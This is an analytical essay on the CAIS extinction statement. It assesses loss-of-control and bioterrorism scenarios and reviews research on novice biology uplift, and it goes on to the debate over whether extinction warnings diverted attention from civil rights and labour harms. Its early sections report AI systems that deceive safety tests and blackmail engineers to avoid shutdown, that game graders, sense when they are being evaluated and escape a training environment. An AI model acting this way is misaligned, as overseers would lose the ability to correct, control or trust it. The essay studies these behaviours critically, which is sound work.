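CAIS later published a summary, *AI Risk*, on its website, with remedies after each category. The summary largely answers the complaint that nobody could act, but it was not yet available when the statement was released, and the signatories had not endorsed it.

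They answer the demand for a path to extinction less well. Hendrycks and colleagues tell a story about each category. In the one about bioterrorism, an extremist group uses a leaked AI model to make a virus, which infects millions before anyone detects it. The story ends with millions dead and leaves open whether anyone contains the outbreak. Hendrycks and colleagues kept it vague to avoid giving anyone ideas. This is a difficulty for the critics' demand, because a mechanism detailed enough for sceptics to check might also be detailed enough for a terrorist to use.

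The choice of categories is also partly a matter of taste. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which tries to model such paths more systematically, describes the way researchers had divided up these dangers as "fairly subjective". A list of categories can show a reader where to look for a mechanism, but each category still needs a sequence of events leading to harm.

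### One scenario, link by link

The overview's most complete account of loss of control is a story called "Treacherous Turn". A company trains an AI system to plan over long periods, and the system comes to understand that it is an AI in training. The company tests it for bias and for taking more power than it needs, and keeps training it until it passes. But the system has only learned how to pass the tests, and it still has a goal of preserving itself that the training failed to remove.

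After its release, the system is helpful because it would otherwise be shut down. People come to trust it, give it more power and supervise it less. Once switching it off would be extremely disruptive, it protects some of its hardware and begins to pursue its own goals. By the time anyone notices, people can hardly stop it from harming or killing those who get in its way.

The story has five links. Hendrycks and colleagues gave arguments for most of them, but every link also contains something they assumed.

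| Link | What they argued | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Companies and governments have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents | The research succeeds |
| Conflicting aims | AI systems often pursue a measure instead of its purpose, and staying in operation helps with almost any goal | This system comes to value its survival for its own sake |
| Access | Competition pushes companies to hand over more tasks | No customer or regulator prevents it |
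| Failure to correct | AI systems have already learned to deceive, and people find it hard to switch off what they depend on | The deception survives every test until it is too late |
| Lethal scale | A rogue AI could design weapons or hire people to act for it | It has both the means and a reason to kill on a huge scale |

Hendrycks and colleagues' evidence on conflicting aims overlaps with fairness research. One example is health software that estimated how ill patients were from how much their care had recently cost. More money went to white patients than to Black patients with the same needs, so the software gave the same score to a white patient and a considerably sicker Black patient. It therefore identified fewer than half as many Black patients for extra care as it should have. A fairness researcher would call this discrimination, and Hendrycks and colleagues also treat it as an example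 of "proxy gaming", in which a system achieves the goal its designers measured but not the one they wanted.

Such cases show that AI systems can pursue the wrong goal, but a system that uses a badly chosen measure of illness is very different from one with a will to survive. To connect the two, the authors suggest that a system might come to value a means as an end, as some people come to love money. They call the section containing this idea "the most speculative".

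The weakest part of the proposed mechanism is the step to human extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues summarise their argument about power-seeking AI in three premises, which they call "plausible but not certain", and conclude that people could lose power over their future. They regard this as a catastrophe in itself. But people who lose power may still survive, and the argument includes no reason why the system would kill everyone.

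Strong evidence for one link can still leave the whole story unlikely. If each of the five links had an even chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole story would have a probability of 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%, and an experiment that made one link certain would raise this only to about 6%. If lethal scale had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the whole story could be no likelier than that, however strong the evidence for the other four links. But this story is only one of several paths, and blocking it would not protect anyone from the virus in the bioterrorism story. The research from 2025 and 2026 bears on separate links in both stories.

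### Novices in a biology laboratory

The bioterrorism scenario depends on AI giving people skills they lack. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people can already create new pathogens, and they predict that AI assistants could give the necessary skills to "orders of magnitude more people".

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this claim. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with access to the internet and the newest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other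 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though chance could explain that difference (P = 0.059). Almost every intermediate step was also reached by more people in the AI group. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

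Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the central tasks, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. The AI might have hindered them slightly or more than doubled their success, but a tenfold increase is hard to reconcile with that range.

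This is good evidence against the prediction for novices using mid-2025 models, but much weaker for trained biologists or late-2026 models. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain. They also warned against treating their result as a worst case.

AI help did improve novices' accuracy on computer-based problems, from about 5% to over 17% in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Results across studies are mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several trials that found no significant benefit and another that reported a 2.53-fold improvement with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In November 2026, the developer Reflection asked novices to write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. It concluded in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that neither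 its own new model nor a rival's gave them material help, although the sample was small, one participant was an outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

In "Treacherous Turn", the company trains its system to pass safety tests and wrongly concludes that the system is safe. Anthropic's researchers ran into a milder version of this problem. In 2025 they had placed models from several companies in invented dilemmas, and some models blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

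The untreated model misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also gave ethical reasons for its choices, the rate fell to 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%. Training on conversations in which a person faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice worked as well as the larger set with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a separate audit of its behaviour.

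The result weakens the conflicting-aims link because it shows that developers can teach a model something that carries over to situations unlike those in its training. But other findings strengthen the failure-to-correct link. Training on near-copies of the test improved the test score without improving behaviour on the separate audits. After Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this way, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A company that looked only at the blackmail test would have made the same mistake as the company in the story.

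*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could receive the same final alignment training and still adopt different values, depending on the documents used earlier in their training. Testers who see a model behave well therefore cannot be sure which values produced the behaviour.

None of this shows that a model was hiding a plan. Kutasov and colleagues blame the blackmail mainly on training that consisted almost entirely of conversations and had not prepared the model to use tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on what it had learned from science fiction about how AI systems behave. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its methods work, so its evidence that near-copies fail is more persuasive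 than its evidence that the alternatives succeed.

### Training that rewards high scores

In three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano gave a more general reason to expect conflicting aims. He invented a widely used method of training AI from human feedback, led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he worries training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people.

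During this kind of training, a model attempts a task, a person or another program scores the attempt, and the training makes whatever earned a high score more likely in future. This works as long as the most helpful answer also gets the best score. If a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, the training reinforces that behavior instead. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a robot arm to grasp a ball and judged its success through a camera. The arm learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

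Better graders can catch such tricks if people know what to look for. Christiano expects this kind of fix to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A much more capable system might find errors in the grading that no person would notice.

Christiano also described how attempts to correct such a system could fail. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reported him saying that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested" and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. If a government tried to shut down a dangerous system, the system could recruit human allies, and the public might be unable to tell whether an AI was out of control or a government was abusing its power.

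Christiano said more about how many people might die than the CAIS story does. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his view that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", by which he means that AI systems would make the decisions and people could not stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if the environment became uninhabitable. An uninhabitable environment is at least a known cause of extinction, and one of the three that Richards and colleagues listed. But Christiano was giving an informed forecast rather than an experimental result, and he did not say that everyone would die.

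### Assumptions that AI has overtaken

Some critics dismissed the danger because AI lacked particular abilities. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Leeds, told the Science Media Centre in 2023 that AI could not reliably construct complex plans. AI agents now often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* explained the problem of conflicting aims fairly but considered it remote, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research. AI agents now do a growing share of that research at the leading companies.

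The capability link is therefore much stronger than these critics assumed. The access link also has some support, since one of OpenAI's agents escaped from its closed training environment in September 2026. But as Richards and colleagues pointed out, AI still needs people to mine its metals and build its power stations, and even an agent that plans well has no obvious way to survive without them.

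### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a path to catastrophe that does not require a superintelligence. She calls the usual kind of scenario, in which an abrupt event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, "decisive". In an "accumulative" catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken the institutions people depend on, until some event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the total is dangerous.

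Her example is set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals can break into household devices. Governments watch their citizens, who have begun to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack using AI shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments cannot restore order because the public no longer trusts any source of information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

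Each problem makes others worse. For instance, when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Kasirzadeh argues that such loops can push a society past a threshold, after which it can be destroyed by a shock it would once have survived.

Much of this path consists of harms that fairness and accountability researchers already document. Kasirzadeh cites Buolamwini and Gebru's audit as evidence of one such harm, discrimination. She also cites an interview in which Hinton said that Gebru's concerns were different from his own and not "existentially serious". If she is right, Hinton was wrong to separate Gebru's concerns from his, and Cristianini was too confident that misinformation could never lead to extinction. Martyn Thomas had already suggested to the Science Media Centre in 2023 that fake evidence might escalate a conflict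 into nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that disinformation, cyberattacks and the concentration of power are causing harm now and could grow into a catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. This explains why a collapse might reach every country, but not why nobody would survive or rebuild. Her definition of an existential catastrophe includes a decline from which humanity never recovers, so her argument does not need to show that AI would cause extinction, which is the risk the CAIS statement named.

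The two kinds of catastrophe also require different precautions. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, to prevent a sudden catastrophe. For an accumulating one, she wants regulators in each sector to share what they observe, as financial regulators do when they watch for a banking crisis. They would need to know how much distrust or unemployment a society can bear, but she leaves measuring such thresholds to future research. Critics can dispute each of her steps, which they could not do with the CAIS sentence, but they cannot test whether the steps add up to a collapse until someone measures the thresholds.

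## Whether extinction warnings drew attention from labour and civil rights

Kasirzadeh's path to catastrophe starts from discrimination, surveillance and lost work, which civil rights groups and unions were already fighting when CAIS published its statement. Critics said the signatories had left out workers and civil rights, and that warnings about extinction drew attention away from both. The one-sentence statement mentions neither, but finding out whether the warnings diverted attention requires evidence of what the public, journalists, donors and governments did afterwards.

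### What the sentence left out

The 22-word statement mentions extinction, pandemics and nuclear war but neither workers nor civil rights, so the critics were right about the omission. It is less clear how much the omission matters, because a text that short leaves out almost everything, and Hendrycks said the day it was released that ignoring present harms would be reckless. The FAccT community's statement never mentioned extinction, but that doesn't show that its signatories were indifferent to it.

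Still, the CAIS signatories chose extinction as the danger from AI to call a global priority. A legislator who read only their one-sentence statement would not have learned that AI had already helped put innocent people in jail.

### Arrests, data work and benefits

Angela Lipps, a grandmother of five from Tennessee, spent most of the second half of 2025 in custody over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes her $10 million lawsuit. According to her complaint, face recognition software matched the photograph on the thief's fake identity card to a picture of Lipps on social media. The detective who requested the arrest warrant allegedly did not investigate further, although the woman in the surveillance footage differed from Lipps in build, features and tattoos.

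Tennessee held Lipps for several months while it dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. In North Dakota she could not pay a $100,000 bond. The authorities dropped the charges after she and her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee. She left jail on Christmas Eve, by which time she had lost her home and car.

The software supplied a bad lead, but police officers made the arrest, so civil liberties groups have sought remedies from the police. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) would prefer lawmakers to ban police use of face recognition, as several American cities have done (ACLU, *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*). Where police keep the technology, it wants strict limits. It won some for Robert Williams, whom police arrested in front of his daughters, as Bender and Hanna describe. Detroit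 paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would not arrest anyone on a match alone (ABC News, *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*). The city must also audit every case since February 2017 in which officers used a match to obtain an arrest warrant, and a court can enforce the agreement for four years (Acker and O'Hara's case summary, *Williams v. City of Detroit*).

Williams settled in June 2024, a year after the CAIS statement, and courts have continued to hear such cases. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the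 technology in recent years. Talk of extinction did not stop these lawsuits, but lawsuits depend less on public attention than on having a plaintiff and a judge, so they provide little evidence about what happened in legislatures.

The labour case concerns ChatGPT, the product that had alarmed Bengio. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that workers in Kenya had read and labelled graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide for a filter that would make ChatGPT less toxic. The lowest-paid workers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023). They worked for Sama, a San Francisco firm that advertised itself as an "ethical AI" company, and OpenAI confirmed that Kenyan workers had helped to build the filter, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers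 who are making platform less toxic* (2023).

The filter protected ChatGPT's users from the kind of text that the workers had to read all day. A company can therefore harm workers in making its product safer, and a warning about only the product's dangers leaves out that harm. DAIR wanted regulators to prevent exploitative labour practices. Workers have also acted for themselves. Perrigo's separate investigation of work done for Facebook in Africa led to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a vote by the affected workers to form a union, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

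Software also helps decide who gets public money. In the Dutch child benefit scandal, the tax authority used risk-scoring software to select families for checks and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, credit investigative journalists with helping to expose it. Critics wanted independent tests of such systems before and after an agency adopts them, a way for people to challenge decisions, and legal liability when things go wrong. They also wanted officials to ask whether a computer should make the decision at all.

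### How attention could move

Dylan Baker told Popular Science that talk of hypothetical risks distracted "the public and regulators" from AI's concrete harms. A warning could distract one of these audiences without affecting the other.

Richards and colleagues offered one of the few accounts of how extinction warnings might draw attention from labour and civil rights. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from each other about what deserves it, so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing. In the essay that The Wire Science also ran, Calo accepted that governments could in theory deal with both kinds of risk, but thought that "in practice, money and attention are finite".

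The mathematician Olle Häggström argued in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that the total attention given to AI is not fixed. If it were, more attention to extinction would mean less for discrimination. But alarm about extinction could also persuade people that AI in general matters, and some of the extra attention would go to its other effects, such as discrimination.

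Suppose a newspaper has ten reporters on AI, two covering extinction and eight covering other subjects. If the editor moves three of the eight to extinction, only five are left on other subjects. If she is instead alarmed enough to double the team and assigns half of it to extinction, ten reporters cover other subjects, up from eight, but their share of the team falls from 80% to 50%. A researcher would then find a good deal of distraction by comparing shares of coverage, but none by counting stories about discrimination.

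In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues set out the distraction argument in premises. The argument assumes that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they advocate self-regulation.
- It lets companies frame public discussion around the future.
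- It leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet.

If talk of existential risk causes these effects, and they distract from present harms, then the talk does too. The philosophers asked whether each effect had occurred, whether the talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk, since it excited investors and frightened researchers at the same time. They also pointed out that executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down.

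The philosophers concluded that the claims behind the distraction argument were "largely unsupported". This is a fair verdict on the evidence critics had offered, but it does not prove that no distraction occurred, and the philosophers allowed that there could be some. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, so the two aims can compete for the same engineers at a company. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter.

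Häggström also pointed out that calling something a distraction assumes it deserves less attention than it gets, which people who think extinction is a serious possibility do not assume. Showing that attention moved would therefore not be enough to show that it should move back. Critics who denied the risk could easily argue that it should, but those who only disputed its priority would need to compare it with other problems, and that comparison depends on how probable extinction is.

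### What survey experiments found

The best evidence is about the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

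Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the change in average ratings among people who read the extinction headlines. A dagger marks results that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment to ask | June 2024 experiment |
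|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12† |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36† | +0.07† |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42† | +0.11† |

If extinction headlines distracted people, the last three rows should contain negative numbers. Only one does, from the May 2024 experiment, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051). The June experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce it. The published June figures imply a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the impact of immediate harm, so any real reduction was probably small. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

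Other studies support this conclusion. In a survey of 82 people, students expressed more support for policies against AI bias if the researcher had first asked them about AI safety. The summary on BlueDot Impact calls the two concerns "memetic allies, rather than rivals", a strong conclusion to draw from such a small sample. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages described nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. If they are right, extinction warnings probably draw little public attention from other issues.

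Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are limited because participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the critics were worried about months of coverage. The scales also let participants avoid choosing between harms. A respondent could give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, and participants did rate the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally, which suggests that ratings on a ten-point scale reveal little about how people would rank the two kinds of harm.

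People who run institutions must choose between issues, because a committee chair may have time for only one hearing and a foundation cannot spend the same dollar on two grants. Officials might also be influenced more by their advisers or the chief executives they meet than by public opinion, so they could spend less time on discrimination even if voters worried about it as much as ever. Hoes made a weaker claim than the paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" occurring at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, accepts the result for individuals but lists funding, expertise, agenda-setting and regulators' attention as open questions.

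### News coverage and web searches

News articles about AI's negative effects mentioned existential risks less often than discrimination, privacy or economic risks. Allaham and colleagues collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and found 16,312 that described negative effects of AI. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of these, discrimination and bias in 13.0%, privacy in 13.6%, and economic risks, including job losses, in about a quarter. European outlets mentioned existential threats somewhat more often, in 9.0% of articles. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also reports that journalists emphasise tangible social harms more than researchers do.

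These figures are averages from 17 months before the statement to 17 months after it, so they cannot show whether the balance changed in May 2023. They also count a mention in the last paragraph as much as a front-page headline. The researchers could read only about a quarter of the articles on their list, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. They used a language model to sort the harms, and judged that it had put about 15% of a sample they checked into an irrelevant category. The gap between 7% and 13% is probably too wide for such errors to explain, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

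In December 2023, an AI governance researcher posted an analysis on an online forum that tried to compare attention before and after the warnings. It is the main source on this question for both Häggström and Swoboda and colleagues. The researcher, who admitted to being closer to the people worried about extinction, looked at Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, new policies and a parallel with environmentalism.

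A burst of news about AI raises searches for all related topics, so the analyst tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from the effect of interest in AI generally. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much searches for a topic usually vary, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for Bender by 0.4. Searches for "algorithmic bias" may have risen by 0.2, though chance could explain that. Searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1.

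For most of the topics, the analyst could not distinguish the effect from zero. The analyst also assumed that nothing else, such as a new product or a lawsuit, influenced several of these searches at once, and conceded that this was false. Copyright is the most interesting exception because the critics had named AI companies' taking of people's work as a harm. But people searched for it much more after the warnings than before, so any distraction only slowed a rise. None of the search terms concerned data workers or wrongful arrest.

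Bender, Whittaker and Narayanan all gained Twitter followers rapidly around the time of the warnings or soon after. This shows that people wanted to hear from the critics, though perhaps mainly about extinction. A journalist who calls Whittaker for a reaction to the CAIS statement draws attention to her, but not necessarily to data workers.

### Grants to the critics' organisations

Funding is easier to measure than attention. The forum analysis listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two important funders of work on present harms. Since the grants ran for different lengths of time, the table shows the average amount per year for each.

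| Recipient and donor | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League, from Ford | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| DAIR, from Ford | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| AI for the People, from MacArthur | $100,000 | $175,000 |
| DAIR, from MacArthur | $500,000 | None listed |

Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, after the warnings. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it. These commitments are hard to reconcile with the fear that donors would quickly abandon the field. The warnings could still have had a slower effect, because foundations often plan grants many months ahead. A few large gifts can also determine a small organisation's budget, as the missing MacArthur grant shows.

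The list also leaves out what donors and governments gave to research on extinction. If that funding grew faster, the critics' organisations could have received more money and still had a smaller share of the total. Government spending may matter more than either kind of funding, since a regulator's budget determines how many complaints it can investigate. The forum analysis contains no figures for government spending.

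### What governments did after May 2023

In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini warned that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". At the end of that month President Biden signed an executive order on AI, the first major American policy after the warnings. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the safety of advanced models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Critics thought the order would be hard to enforce or that it neglected training data, but the forum analyst found none who complained that it neglected present harms.

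President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered labour and civil rights as well as safety. It is the strongest evidence from policy against the charge that extinction warnings drew attention from those issues, though nobody knows what the order would have contained without the warnings. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, ending its safety provisions along with those on labour and civil rights.

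Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, privacy, deepfakes and transparency in the second half of 2023, but introducing a bill takes little time, and none had become law when the forum analysis appeared. California is a better test because its governor had to sign or veto the bills he received. In 2024 Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues cite this as a sign that politicians can weigh warnings about the future without neglecting the present. But the legislature had already spent time on the vetoed bill, and lost time was one of the critics' concerns.

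The European AI Act is weaker evidence on this question than it looks. The law, adopted in 2024, put strict duties on AI used in hiring, public benefits and policing, and added others for the most powerful general-purpose models. But legislators had drafted most of the rules on high-risk uses before the spring of 2023, so these rules show only that the warnings did not displace an existing plan. Some members of the European Parliament doubted the pause letter's claims about extinction but answered it with a letter of their own, which may even have sped up the law.

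The critics' strongest example is the AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Of its four roundtables on risk, three covered subjects related to extinction and one covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but thought other international processes and national governments could handle them better.

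The forum analyst found this reasonable and compared it to environmental policy, in which countries meet to discuss climate change but deal with litter at home. The comparison fits an arrest in Detroit, but the Kenyan data workers' case was as international as anything on the summit's agenda. Their pay depended on a contract between two companies in San Francisco, and they could hardly expect an American regulator to protect them.

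*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that Britain's House of Lords said fears for human existence were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. But the near-term security risks the Lords named were cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. Officials who stop discussing extinction may therefore turn to these risks and still not address data workers' pay or wrongful arrest.

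### What civil society groups asked for

Two documents from the autumn of 2023 record what campaigners thought governments were neglecting. On 17 October, while the Senate was holding closed meetings on AI, Human Rights Watch and 86 other human rights and civil rights organisations wrote to Congress. In the letter, included in Human Rights Watch's *US: Congress must regulate artificial intelligence to protect rights* (2023), the groups said that the risks of AI "are not theoretical" and cited hiring software that created barriers for disabled people, women, older people and people of colour. They added that the great majority of people arrested after a wrong face recognition match were Black.

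The groups behind the letter welcomed the "intense attention" Congress was giving AI and thanked senators for including some civil society leaders in the first meeting. They wanted later meetings to focus on present harms and to hear from the people affected. The letter doesn't mention extinction or say that anyone had been excluded because of it. It is good evidence of what these groups wanted, but much weaker evidence that extinction warnings had drawn attention away from it. At one of the later meetings, Schumer did ask everyone for their p(doom), which took time that could have gone to subjects such as hiring software.

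In a joint statement published by the AI Now Institute, participants at the British summit wrote that "only a small subset" of civil society groups working on AI had been invited, and that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts could concentrate power further. They asked governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing and give regulators power to impose sanctions. They also wanted AI safety research to study systems where people use them, not only in laboratories.

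The signatories included the Algorithmic Justice League and Deborah Raji, a researcher who audits AI systems, but also the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. They called action on present harms "critical groundwork" for dealing with later ones, since both would need the same institutions and laws. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, took a similar position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The group said it took long-term risks seriously but objected to debates driven by extreme hopes and fears while powerful systems already needed governing.

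The invitations are the most direct evidence that existential risk affected who was heard, because the organisers chose the summit's subject and its guests together. But the participants' statement does not give the number of invitations, and there was no summit on a different subject whose guest list could be compared. The participants thought that fears about the most advanced models might have been the reason for the meeting, so without those fears Britain might have invited more civil rights groups to discuss AI, or it might not have held a summit at all.

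## Why few fairness and accountability scholars signed

CAIS's list of signatories contains few scholars of fairness and accountability. Supporters often cite the list as a record of what experts believe, but it also depended partly on whom the organisers approached, as did the guest list that civil society groups complained about at the Bletchley summit. Readers cannot tell from the list whether an absent scholar disbelieved the warning, thought it less urgent than their own subject, refused to sign alongside company executives, or never received an invitation.

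### Ethicists and people near the field

A week after the release, the Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that philosophers, ethicists and legal scholars had signed alongside AI experts. This was true, but most ethicists don't study algorithmic discrimination. Signatories Peter Singer and Peter Railton are moral philosophers, and Laurie Zoloth, who also signed, is a bioethicist who holds a chair in religion and ethics at the University of Chicago. All three could assess whether extinction would be uniquely bad without experience auditing algorithms.

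Six other signatories worked closer to fairness and accountability. Marian Croak was the vice president in charge of Google's centre for responsible AI, and Thryn Shapira led AI ethics for Google Photos. Adam Kalai of Microsoft Research and Alekh Agarwal of Google Research had published on fairness in machine learning. Marina Jirotka is a professor of human-centred computing at Oxford, and Nick Couldry is a social theorist who has compared technology companies' collection of personal data to colonialism. Four of the six worked for Google or Microsoft, so they had less reason than most to mind signing alongside those companies' executives. But Couldry signed too, although he is a severe critic of the industry.

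The list also includes Adam Seth Litwin, who studies industrial and labour relations at Cornell, and Gabriella Blum, a professor of human rights and humanitarian law at Harvard, so some scholars of labour and human rights did sign.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) displays several hundred signatories on its page and keeps the rest behind a "Show More" button. Gebru, Buolamwini, Deborah Raji, Arvind Narayanan and Abeba Birhane, who studies the data used to train AI systems, are among the best-known fairness researchers, and none of them is among the names displayed. The Narayanan who is listed is Srinivas Narayanan, an OpenAI vice president. All five researchers signed the FAccT community's statement two weeks after the CAIS statement. The displayed names also include none of the five members of FAccT's executive committee.

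### Ten names on both lists

Ten people appear on both FAccT's list and the displayed part of the CAIS list. Five of them do technical research on making AI safe or keeping it under control: Andrew Critch, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Zachary Kenton, David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy. A sixth, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, directs a Cambridge programme on the future of AI and has spent much of his career studying extreme risks.

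The other four are harder to classify. Nicolas Moës worked on European AI governance at The Future Society, a think tank, and Vincent Conitzer is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. Brian Christian wrote *The Alignment Problem*, a book about both biased software and the difficulty of controlling advanced AI. Atoosa Kasirzadeh is the philosopher who later argued that present harms could accumulate into a catastrophe. Neither list gives people's specialisms, so other readers might divide the ten differently, but at least six came from safety research.

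The ten are about 4% of the more than 250 people who signed the FAccT statement. The true overlap may be larger, because the hidden part of the CAIS list could include more FAccT signatories. Still, most of the ten are safety researchers, and hardly any are known mainly for work on fairness.

Much of this imbalance may come from what signatories had to endorse. A safety researcher could sign the FAccT statement without contradicting her own views, since it called for the use of existing tools and did not deny any future danger. A fairness scholar who signed the CAIS statement had to accept that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which many of her colleagues disputed.

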